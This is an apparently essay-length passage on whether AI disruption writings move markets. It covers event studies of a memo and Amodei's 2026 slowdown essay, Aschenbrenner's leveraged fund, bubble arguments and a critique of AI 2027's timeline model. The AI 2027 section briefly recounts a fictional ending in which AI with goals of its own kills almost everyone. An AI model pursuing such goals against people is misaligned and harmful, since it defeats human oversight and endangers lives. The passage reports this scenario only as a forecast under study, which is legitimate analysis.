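Taboga does learn something from which companies' shares fell. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% in both periods, but in January 2025 the losses were concentrated among companies that supply computing power. DeepSeek's low reported costs had suggested that AI companies would need fewer chips. In July 2026 the Chinese AI laboratories Zhipu AI and MiniMax lost 35% and 17%, while Nvidia lost less than 5%. Kimi K3 wasn't especially cheap, so it mainly threatened companies selling similar models. Other news at the time could explain these patterns only if it happened to affect the same companies in the same proportions.

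### The missing study of the memo

Nobody appears to have published an event study of CitriniResearch's memo or Amodei's essay. The closest is in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which examines 31 companies around 24 February to see how investors reacted to Anthropic's claims about COBOL. Eight of the companies, including IBM and Accenture, earn money by maintaining other companies' old software. Another sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that use such software. The study compares both groups with seven large software and cloud companies.

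The published totals cover several days, but subtracting one from another shows when the losses occurred:

| Group | Average abnormal return on 23 February | Total for 24 and 25 February |
|---|---|---|
| Eight companies that maintain old software | −5.5% | −0.9% |
| Sixteen financial companies | −2.9% | +0.3% |

Most of the movement came on Monday, when investors were reacting to both the memo and the blog post. Financial companies fell along with IBM and its rivals, even though a tool that makes old software cheaper to replace should help banks that are stuck with it. One possible reason is CitriniResearch's memo, which describes card issuers losing their fees and insurers losing money on loans. The memo names American Express and Capital One, which are both among the sixteen companies. Tariffs are another possible reason, since bank shares tend to fall when investors expect the economy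 to slow down.

The comparison group may also hide part of the effect. It includes the software company ServiceNow, whose layoffs and falling shares are an early turning point in the memo. If fear of AI pushed down ServiceNow and similar companies on Monday, subtracting their returns makes the other companies' losses look smaller. Trading volume rose almost as much in the comparison group as among the companies that maintain old software, which suggests that the comparison group was affected too. The study's margins of error are probably also too narrow, because eight companies' reactions to the same news on the same day aren't independent evidence.

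An economist could use minute-by-minute prices to better separate the memo's effect from that of Anthropic's post. The memo and the tariff announcement were both public before trading opened on Monday, whereas Anthropic published its post during the day. If IBM's share price was steady until the post appeared, the memo probably had little to do with its fall. The economist could also compare the companies van Geelen and Shah named with close competitors they left out. Tariffs and a general fear of AI should affect both groups about equally, so any extra loss among the named companies would point to the memo.

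### Old information on a new front page

The memo contained hardly any new facts about DoorDash or Mastercard. According to a common textbook theory, share prices already reflect all public information, so an article that only rearranges public facts shouldn't move them. However, at least one such article has moved a share price sharply.

On Sunday, 3 May 1998, *The New York Times* ran a front-page article about two experimental drugs that had destroyed tumours in mice by cutting off their blood supply. The article mentioned EntreMed, a small company with rights to the drugs. EntreMed's shares, which had closed at about $12 on Friday, opened at $85 on Monday and finished the day near $52. But the journal *Nature* had published the main results more than five months earlier, and the *Times* had covered them on an inside page.

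EntreMed's shares stayed above $30 for the following three weeks, and shares in other biotechnology companies also rose. In November 1998 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that other laboratories had failed to reproduce the results. EntreMed's shares fell 24% that day but still cost about twice as much as before the front-page article. Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, who described the episode in a 2001 paper, concluded that public attention alone can raise a share price for a long time.

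EntreMed is a single case, chosen because it was extreme. It was also a small company, so a modest number of excited buyers could push up its share price. The same amount of enthusiasm or fear would have much less effect on Visa's.

Paul Tetlock looked for a more typical effect in a 2007 study of a daily *Wall Street Journal* column about the stock market. He used a computer program to count the words from various categories in each column from 1984 to 1999, then combined the counts into a measure of pessimism. When pessimism was one standard deviation higher than usual, the Dow Jones index fell by an extra 0.08% the next day, but most of the loss disappeared within a week. Tetlock argued that real information about companies' prospects would have had a lasting effect, so the quick recovery suggests that the column's gloom had mainly influenced investors' mood.

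The S&P 500's rebound on 24 February fits Tetlock's pattern, but the one per cent fall before it was about twelve times the effect he found. Either the memo had an extraordinary influence on investors' mood or, more plausibly, other news caused much of the fall. Not every share recovered. The companies that maintain old software fell slightly further behind the comparison group on Tuesday and Wednesday, as one would expect if investors had learned something lasting about their business. War broke out in the Middle East soon afterwards, so prices from the following weeks can't settle the question.

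Neither study completely separates the effect of an article from the effect of the events behind it. Joseph Engelberg and Christopher Parsons found a way to do that in 2011. When a large American company announces its earnings, the announcement is the same everywhere, but some local newspapers cover it and others don't. Engelberg and Parsons compared trading by customers of one discount broker in 19 regions around large cities between 1991 and 1996. Local coverage increased local trading in the company's shares by between 8% and nearly 50%, depending on how they calculated it. The extra trading followed the timing of the local coverage, and the link broke down when extreme weather was likely to have disrupted newspaper deliveries.

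This is strong evidence that coverage makes people trade, but weaker evidence about prices, because Engelberg and Parsons measured how much individual customers traded, and every extra buyer needs a seller. Their method would also be hard to apply to the memo, which spread nationwide over one weekend.

Rearranging known facts can sometimes be useful to investors. Many knew that AI agents could compare prices and that card networks charge shops 2–3%, but may never have connected the two. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang gave the argument some support by writing in response to the memo that the industry would "need to adapt". Some of the selling could therefore have been a sensible response to a good point made in a work of fiction.

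### Amodei's essay and the trading of 14 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, 12 September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The essay was about 3,800 words long, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and thought that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

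1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
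3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Several hours before the American markets opened on Monday, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described other AI leaders' support for the idea. Investors were therefore reacting to the endorsements as well as the essay.

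Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that by late that morning Nvidia had fallen more than 3%, and Intel, AMD and Marvell between 5% and 6%. An index of chip makers was down almost 6%. But Alphabet had risen nearly 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, although all three spend heavily on AI.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. Chip makers depend on other companies building data centres, whereas Microsoft and Google can stop building if AI progress slows and still collect income from the data centres they already have. In an invented example, a cloud company takes in $100 billion a year from its operations and spends $80 billion of it on new data centres, leaving $20 billion. If it halves that spending and its income stays the same, it has $60 billion left, while Nvidia loses some of the $40 billion no longer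 being spent. Luria pointed out that something similar happened when Amazon cut back its warehouse building after the pandemic.

Investors had other bad news on 14 September. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. This news could explain a general fall in shares, including a steeper fall for chip makers, which usually drop further than the market on a bad day. It does not readily explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. The split is therefore better evidence that investors were responding to the proposed slowdown than a general fall would have been.

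This evidence isn't conclusive. Amazon fell 1.6% despite spending heavily on data centres, perhaps because expensive oil hurts a company that delivers parcels. The analyst Dan Ives thought Meta might gain for a different reason, because a pause at Anthropic and OpenAI would give it time to catch up. Roytburg's figures are from the morning, so some of these moves may have shrunk or reversed by the close.

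### Why a chief executive's plans are news

Van Geelen and Shah couldn't cause the layoffs they described at ServiceNow and knew no more about the company's plans than other outsiders, so they could influence investors only by making a convincing argument. Amodei runs one of the companies whose demand for computing power keeps chip makers busy, and he knows its plans and can change them. When he says he wants to slow down, a slowdown becomes more likely whether or not his reasons are good, and more likely still if his main competitor agrees.

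The probability calculation for CitriniResearch's memo also works here. If a real slowdown would reduce the value of chip makers by 30%, a 6% fall would mean that investors had raised the probability of a slowdown by 20 percentage points over one weekend. That seems a large increase for a proposal that ruled out halting training and depended on rivals and governments for two of its three steps. Higher interest rates probably caused part of the fall, or investors expected a slowdown to reduce chip makers' value by more than 30%.

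An executive can also state an intention without giving anything up. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell its shares to the public. A company in that position might gain from limits that keep its competitors behind it, or from looking responsible even if no limits followed. Investors have good reason to give more weight to statements that require some sacrifice from the speaker. Giving outside evaluators access to Anthropic required some, but it didn't reduce the number of chips anyone would buy.

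Luria was sceptical for a similar reason. He told Roytburg that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training, and that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". He also thought a slowdown would work only if every company joined.

In the sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The decision had a date and a cost, so investors had something firmer to price than in September. It still fell short of what Luria had asked for, because it applied to only one company and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

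## Whether repeated predictions inflate a bubble

Shares fell after CitriniResearch's memo and again after Amodei's September essay. Critics more often accuse disruption essays of pushing prices up. They say that years of predictions about AI's vast power have persuaded investors to pay too much for AI companies. The accusation describes a loop with four links, and each needs its own evidence:

| Link | Evidence it needs |
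|---|---|
| A prediction of vast AI power raises the profits that investors expect | Expectations rise because of the prediction, by more than new facts about AI would justify |
| Money flows into AI companies, which spend it on chips and data centres | Investors would have put in less without the prediction |
| Journalists and investors treat the rising prices and spending as confirmation | People grow more confident because prices rose, whatever happened to products and sales |
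| The confirmation attracts more money | Purchases follow earlier price rises, and prices end up well above what expected income justifies |

A powerful technology can be a poor business, so AI's power is weaker evidence of future profits than it seems. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Jason Furman explains that customers can easily switch between AI models. Claude will even tell users who complain about the bill how to move to ChatGPT. If this competition keeps prices low, most of the benefit goes to users. Krugman adds that the biggest spenders of the dot-com years captured little of the gains from the internet.

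Bond prices also give some reason to doubt that investors believe the boldest predictions. People who expect to be far richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that low long-term rates therefore showed that markets weren't expecting AI to transform the economy soon. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later found that long-term rates on US bonds tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Rates should have risen if the releases were convincing investors that explosive growth was near. Shareholders can still expect large profits at a few companies without expecting explosive growth across the whole economy.

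### Shiller's feedback account

Robert Shiller, whose epidemic model describes how stories spread, explained the rest of the loop in *Irrational Exuberance*, published in March 2000, the month internet shares peaked. In his account, a price rise begins for an ordinary reason, such as a promising invention. The first buyers make money, and their friends and colleagues hear about it. People repeat stories about a new era to explain the gains, and the stories sound more convincing because prices are rising. More people then buy, which raises prices again, and this can happen without anyone lying. The process ends when prices stop rising, because many buyers owned the shares only in the hope of further rises.

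A prediction moves prices more when buyers react more strongly to past gains. If good news raises a share price by 10%, and each rise attracts buyers who cause another rise half as large, the rises of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 10% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20%. If each new rise is instead 80% as large as the last, the total is 10% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50%. In the second market, an essay that justified a 1% rise would cause a 5% rise.

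In 2014, Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six surveys of investors and found that they expected the highest returns after prices had risen, when later returns were usually poor.

A steep rise in share prices doesn't prove there is a bubble, however. In 2019 Greenwood, Shleifer and Yang You found forty cases since the 1920s in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, the shares fell by at least 40% over the next two years. But average returns after the forty booms weren't unusually low, because many of the other industries kept rising, some of them very steeply.

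### A small chance of a very large return

The rival view is that a high price can be a sensible bet. Furman summarised it as "small probabilities of infinity", meaning that Anthropic doesn't need a high chance of taking over the world economy to be worth what investors pay for it.

A hypothetical share will be worth $2,000 if an AI company comes to dominate the economy and $20 if it doesn't. If the chance of dominance is 5%, the share is worth 0.05 × $2,000 + 0.95 × $20 = $119 on average. Buying it for $100 is therefore reasonable, but the buyer has a 95% chance of losing 80% of the money. After such a loss, almost everyone would say there had been a bubble.

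If bad news reduces the chance from 5% to 3%, the share is worth $79.40, a third less than before. Sensible investors can therefore also cause violent price swings, and they can react strongly to an essay if it contains a good argument.

In 2006, Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi applied a version of this reasoning to the dot-com years. They argued that a young company's value rises with uncertainty about its growth, because growth compounds. A dollar of profit that grows 10% a year becomes $6.73 after twenty years. If it is equally likely to grow 20% a year or not at all, the average result is $19.67, even though the average growth rate is the same. Pástor and Veronesi thought the share prices of internet companies might have been justified, because uncertainty about those companies was extreme.

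This defence can be used to justify nearly any price, since nobody can measure a 5% chance of dominating the economy. One partial check is to add up the chances of success implied by rival companies' share prices. If investors price five companies as though each had a 30% chance of winning the same market, the chances add up to 150% and at least some of the shares cost too much. Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran call this mistake the "big market delusion". Another check is how investors respond when a price rises without other news. Somebody making a calculated bet should find the share less attractive at the higher price, while somebody caught in Shiller's loop finds it more attractive.

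Furman doesn't trust his own judgement of bubbles. He called Tesla one in April 2017, and its shares have since risen by about 2,000%.

### What the dot-com years showed

The dot-com boom is the best-studied case of investors paying for a story about technology. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau examined 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999, often by adding ".com". In the ten days around the announcement, the average company's shares gained about 74% more than the market's movement would explain. Companies that did little or no business online benefited too, and the gains didn't quickly disappear.

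After the crash, Cooper, Rau and other colleagues studied companies that took the ".com" out of their names. Their shares also rose, by about 64% over sixty days. It is hard to think of business reasons why adding and removing the same four characters should both raise share prices so much, even though a name change can signal a real change of strategy. But most of the companies, like EntreMed, were small, so their share prices were easy to move.

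A much larger study found little support for the idea that the press inflated the bubble. Utpal Bhattacharya, Neal Galpin, Rina Ray and Xiaoyun Yu collected 171,488 news items from 1996 to 2000 about 458 newly listed internet companies and 458 similar companies in other industries. They classified each item as good, bad or neutral. Reporters covered the internet companies more favorably than the others while prices rose, and more harshly once prices fell.

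From January 1997 to the peak in March 2000, internet shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than non-internet shares. The difference in news coverage explained 2.9% of that gap, or about 48 points. Investors also reacted less to good news about an internet company than to the same amount of good news about another company, apparently because they allowed for the enthusiasm of the coverage.

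Bhattacharya and colleagues measured news about individual companies. A widely shared belief that the internet would change everything would have raised the prices of all internet shares, even on days when nobody wrote about them, so it could have had a large effect that the study didn't detect. The ".com" results suggest that it did, since investors paid more for companies associated with the internet without any news about their earnings. A disruption essay is closer to that general belief than to an article about one company. The dot-com evidence therefore doesn't rule out that essays inflated prices, although it counts against the simpler idea that flattering coverage did.

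Investors' mood may also come before the stories. The financial writer Greenberg, in *How Dangerous Is This Market?*, quotes the analyst Peter Atwater's rule that "stories follow mood". Atwater thought that investors accepted wild stories to justify buying Nvidia in 2025 and equally wild ones to justify selling in February 2026. If he is right, an investor who had never seen a disruption essay would have found another reason to make the same trade.

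### *Situational Awareness* and its fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner invested other people's money based on his own predictions about AI. He published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He argued that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year and that better methods multiplied its effect by roughly the same amount, so effective computing power grew about tenfold a year. He extended that trend to arrive at his 2027 date for an automated AI researcher, which he thought might then set off an intelligence explosion.

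Aschenbrenner also roughly estimated that worldwide AI investment would be $500 billion in 2026 and rise to $1 trillion a year by 2027. Actual spending has matched or exceeded that pace. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that four large American technology companies alone planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them.

Later in 2024 he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to invest in companies that would profit if he was right. Early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in companies that make memory chips and run data centres, and took a private stake in Anthropic. Regulatory filings compiled by the GitHub user kiankyars (2026) list $255 million of reported holdings at the end of 2024 and $5.5 billion a year later. *The power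 couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund's capital eventually reached $45 billion.

Most of that growth probably came from rising share prices. By March 2026 the main fund had sold stakes worth only $1.76 billion, to 93 investors. The essay may have helped Aschenbrenner raise that money, but its readers can't have supplied much of the $45 billion unless they invested far more in the next few months.

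The fund had also borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, which made it vulnerable to a fairly small fall in prices. Suppose a fund has $1 billion, borrows $3 billion and owns $4 billion of shares. If the shares drop by 10%, they are worth $3.6 billion, the debt is still $3 billion, and the fund's own money has shrunk to $600 million. To get back to three borrowed dollars for each of its own, the fund has to cut its holdings to $2.4 billion by selling a third of its shares, which pushes the price down further.

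This happened in July 2026, when investors worried that spending on AI infrastructure was producing no clear returns, and some of the memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, so Aschenbrenner had to sell. Rival traders worked out what he owned and bet against it. Just before the market opened on 30 July, the investment firm Citadel bought most of his public shares at more than 10% below market value, and he used the money to repay his lenders. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run. The fund kept its stake in Anthropic and was left with about $10 billion, the latest reported total.

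Other investors lost money too. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributes part of the trading firm's July loss to its stake in Situational Awareness and part to bad bets on Asian shares. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading, and that such inquiries can end without action.

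Even so, the fund made money for investors who had been in it since January. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). These figures imply that a dollar invested on 1 January grew to about $5.39 by the end of June, then shrank to $1.89 by the end of September. They do not include the fall in AI shares in October.

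A later filing looks even worse, but Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warns that it shows only part of what the fund owns. Funds have to list their American shares in these filings, but the filings leave out private stakes, such as the fund's stake in Anthropic at the time.

People treated the fund's profits as confirmation of Aschenbrenner's predictions. Roytburg writes that he became known as the "Nostradamus of AI" after building the fund. His gains were evidence that he had been right about demand for chips and electricity, and perhaps that he bought before other investors noticed. But they didn't show whether AI would soon be able to replace AI researchers, and neither did his losses, since a fund with the same shares and no debt could have waited for prices to recover.

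Aschenbrenner has since made more specific predictions. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and expected most of today's companies to lose their value on the way. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund has stopped borrowing and isn't accepting new investors for now. The letter therefore can't bring in new subscriptions at the moment, but Aschenbrenner does benefit if people who read the leaked copy buy Anthropic shares.

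### Whether alarm is marketing

Aschenbrenner's readers could at least see how he might profit from optimism. Some critics think that frightening predictions raise money too. The writer O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years, I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, contends that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype about AI and serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes the argument in more detail:

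1. The people who warn most loudly about superintelligence, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, are building it.
2. Their warnings make them look like reluctant guardians who understand a terrible danger better than anyone else.
3. Guardians need enormous amounts of capital, light regulation and the authority to decide for everyone.
4. Meanwhile the public pays less attention to harm that AI is already doing, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

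This argument has some merit. A warning can also serve as advertising, and a company that claims to be more careful than its rivals gives investors a reason to want it to win.

But plenty of people who give similar warnings have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep their shares. These cases are strong evidence that people can believe the warnings sincerely, but investors might still respond to a sincere warning in the way O'Connell describes.

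The fall in chip makers' shares after Amodei's September essay is more relevant to the effect. An executive who wanted to attract capital to the industry would be unlikely to choose a message that made a slowdown seem more likely, though a private company may care more about its own reputation than about its suppliers' share prices. CitriniResearch's memo differs because it mostly hurt companies that AI might undercut. A warning like that could even encourage investors to move their money into AI.

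Anthropic's share sale and Nvidia's success are weak evidence on whether repeated predictions of AI disruption inflate a bubble. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus puts "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" at the top of its list of risks, and the company still raised a record sum. But American law requires companies to disclose serious risks before they sell shares, and doing so offers some protection against lawsuits. Investors also had ordinary reasons to buy, including fast-growing sales. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long dismissed talk of AI catastrophe, and his company has sold more AI hardware than any other, which shows only that a company can succeed without raising alarm.

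O'Sullivan's claim about light regulation fits badly with his own examples. He complains that an American executive order and a British government taskforce concentrated on advanced models because of hypothetical risks, but the order also required developers of those models to report to the government. A critic could argue that large companies can meet such rules more easily than small ones. The warnings would then be a way to keep out competitors, which is a different accusation from using them to raise money.

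A proper test of the fundraising claim would check whether AI companies whose leaders warn more about danger raise more money than others with similar products and sales. Even that test would be inconclusive, because only a handful of companies are comparable.

### The boom at the end of 2026

By late November 2026, investors were less enthusiastic than in the summer. The S&P 500 had recently dropped 10% from its peak, and the Nasdaq-100, which has a higher share of technology companies, had briefly dropped 20%. Sterling reports that the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology companies, lost about 40% between its mid-year peak and late October.

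In *The four ‘O’s that shape a bubble*, the investor Sharma (2026) looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, over-ownership, over-investment and over-leverage. The late-2026 evidence is mixed on all of them except perhaps over-leverage.

**Overvaluation.** Sharma observed that inflation-adjusted prices rose about tenfold over ten to fifteen years in major past bubbles, and that American technology shares had recently matched this. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share. *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (The Korea Times, 2026) put its market value the next day at $1.2 trillion, about 40 times its sales over the past year, which implies sales of at least $30 billion. If Anthropic kept a quarter of its sales as profit, investors would be paying 160 times profit, and sales would have to grow eightfold to bring that down to a more ordinary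 20. Tangermann reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, so eightfold growth is conceivable, but also that the company lost $42 billion that year.

**Over-ownership.** Krugman remembers bars showing financial news instead of sport in the late 1990s, and sees no such popular obsession now. Small investors did put about $772 million into Anthropic on its first day of trading, a record in the data cited by *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (The News International, 2026). But the company had raised $93.5 billion, more than a hundred times as much. Funds that copy a share index may also buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, regardless of their managers' views on superintelligence.

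The $720 billion or more of planned spending has run into physical limits, and some AI hardware is being kept in warehouses until there is electricity to run it. A company that expects its data centres to fill up would call this a delay, but a sceptic would see it as a sign that the industry has bought too much too soon.

The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman that large technology companies at first paid for most of their spending from their own income, but now borrow much more. He thinks AI is "probably a bubble", mainly because planned spending exceeds any plausible projection of earnings.

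Analysts also worry about circular financing. In a simplified case, Nvidia invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then reports $10 billion of sales, which other investors may take as evidence of independent demand. The spending can therefore make itself seem justified, although the chips are real and the start-up may find paying customers for them.

Profit forecasts can mislead in a similar way. Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management calculated that analysts have predicted average earnings growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies since 1985, while the companies have achieved about 7% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *"Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999"*). Over five years, $100 of earnings would grow to $184 at the predicted rate and $140 at the actual one. Lamont thinks investors see good results and project them too far forward. The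 same error appears in decades when hardly anyone was writing about superintelligence, so it can occur without essays on the subject.

Professional opinion remains divided. In September, the research firm Capital Economics saw "plenty of signs" of a late-stage bubble, and its best guess was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026). The economist Roubini (2026), in *The AI boom is not a bubble*, thinks circular financing is a valid concern but an exaggerated one. He blames the autumn's falls largely on Huang's brief departure from Nvidia. Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*, describes one camp that sees a delayed boom with shares at a discount, and another that fears spending could stop suddenly.

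Anthropic's shares rose above $111 on their first day but had fallen below the $83 offer price by 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Aschenbrenner's letter about superintelligence in 2028 has the same date. Bold predictions were as common that autumn as in the spring, so they evidently can't keep prices up on their own, though they may have helped to raise them.

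### Overpriced shares, too many data centres or a failed technology

People who say that the AI bubble will burst can mean three different things:

| What goes wrong | Historical example | What it would look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investors pay too much for shares | Cisco, which makes networking equipment, in 2000 | Prices fall although AI companies' sales keep growing |
| Companies build more than customers need | Fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s | Working data centres stand idle or rent out chips at a loss |
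| The technology doesn't do its job well enough | Expert systems in the late 1980s | Customers stop using AI because it costs more than it is worth |

Cisco's annual revenue has roughly tripled since 2000, but its shares didn't return to their peak price until December 2025. An investor who bought Cisco at the 2000 peak because they expected the internet to transform business was right about the technology but waited a quarter of a century to break even. The same could happen to a reader of *Situational Awareness* who buys AI shares, even if AI does everything Aschenbrenner expects. Competition could keep AI companies' profits low, or the profits could go to companies that don't exist yet.

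The economist and investor Janeway (2025), in *Pinpointing The AI Bubble’s Economic Fundamentals*, thinks that rising investment is fuelling soaring valuations, as it did in earlier bubbles. A version of the same commentary, Project Syndicate's *In Search of the AI Bubble’s Economic Fundamentals* (2025), adds that the damage from a collapse will depend on whether it spreads from financial markets to the wider economy. Debt makes that more likely. If a data centre loses half its value, the shareholders bear the loss when the company has used its own money, but when it has borrowed, its lenders may lose money too and lend less to other businesses.

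Overbuilding can leave something useful behind. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but passengers used many of the lines for generations. Much of the fibre-optic cable that telephone companies laid in the 1990s was unused in 2002 but later carried streaming video. AI chips age much faster than rails or cables. Buildings and power connections from 2026 may still be valuable in fifteen years, but a chip that spends its first two years in a warehouse has probably lost a good part of its useful life.

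## Testing the prediction of self-accelerating AI

Dated predictions are better evidence than share prices of whether AI will speed up its own development. Share prices are poor evidence because they also depend on competition, interest rates and debt. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes many predictions for 2025 and 2026, and its authors have publicly graded them.

### The scenario and its date

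Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland started the project in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that Alexander's rewriting was probably a very large part of the scenario's success.

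The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American AI company. In early 2026 AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so it gets as far in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, and AI takes over nearly all the coding. By the end of that year AI is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending the companies keep racing, and AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months, which is enough to prevent this. Lifland says he and his co-authors tried to write a hopeful ending that relied less on luck, but couldn't make the international politics realistic.

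The title of *AI 2027* misled some readers about when its authors expected AI that could do all human work. 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but by publication his median had moved later, and his colleagues' medians were later still. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, can still think the event will probably come after 2030.

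### How the authors estimated the date

In an appendix, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". They meant AI that does any coding task the company's best engineer can do, thirty times as fast, and cheaply enough to run thirty copies for every human engineer. Their simpler method extends METR's time horizons:

1. Start from 15 minutes, the length of task that the best model of March 2025 completed 80% of the time.
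2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic, the co-author, chose six weeks of work and Lifland chose ten years.
3. Assume that the time horizon doubles in 4.5 months at first.
4. Decide whether later doublings take equally long. Lifland gave a 45% chance to equal doublings, 45% to each one taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each one taking longer.
5. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, then adjust for AI's own help with the research.

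Six weeks of work is about a thousand times 15 minutes, or ten doublings. If every doubling takes the same time, the ten take 45 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take 29 months and end in August 2027. Lifland's ten years requires about 16 doublings, which take 72 months at a constant pace or 37 months if they speed up. The choice in step 4 therefore affects the answer as much as the choice between six weeks and ten years.

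A second method started from a test of AI research tasks and added estimates for everything the test left out. Lifland and Jurkovic also allowed for factors outside both methods, which gave median forecasts of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch had a median of 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch emphasizes the work of choosing an approach, dividing tasks among a team of agents and combining the results.

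Lifland told AXRP that the timeline forecasts changed little in the story, partly because he and his colleagues did them late and partly because moving the story to another year would have required a lot of rewriting. The forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The story's date came from Kokotajlo's earlier judgement, so an error in the calculations doesn't show that the date is wrong, but the calculations also give it little support.

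### What critics found

The most thorough criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, however short it was at the start. A Reddit user changed the starting point in the AI 2027 code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

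The 10% is therefore one of the most important numbers in the calculation. At 5%, the infinite point would come in 2032. Lifland and Jurkovic varied most of their other inputs between simulations but kept this one fixed. titotal also fitted two curves to METR's measurements and found that they matched almost equally well, even though by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months.

Lifland defended the curve to AXRP by arguing that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the curve must reach infinity at some point. He also thinks that someone who can do a hundred-year task needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one minute to five means learning many. Both ideas are plausible, but neither shows when this would happen. Lifland says the method's two biggest limitations are that the curve's shape is hard to set and that people disagree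 wildly about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need.

Some of the faults were plain mistakes. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the graph the authors published beside the story, and later shared as its prediction, hadn't come from their simulations. Lifland and Jurkovic also found a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would help with research along the way and shifted the model's median by about nine months. Lifland revised both methods within weeks of publication, which moved his medians from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030.

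A reply, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thanks titotal for the substantive criticism but objects that the critique in several places demands too close a match with past data. The objection is fair because a forecaster may have good reasons to expect a trend to change. The forecast then depends on those reasons, and in December 2025 the AI 2027 forecasters added a disclaimer that their forecast relied "substantially on intuitive judgment".

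### Predictions and outcomes

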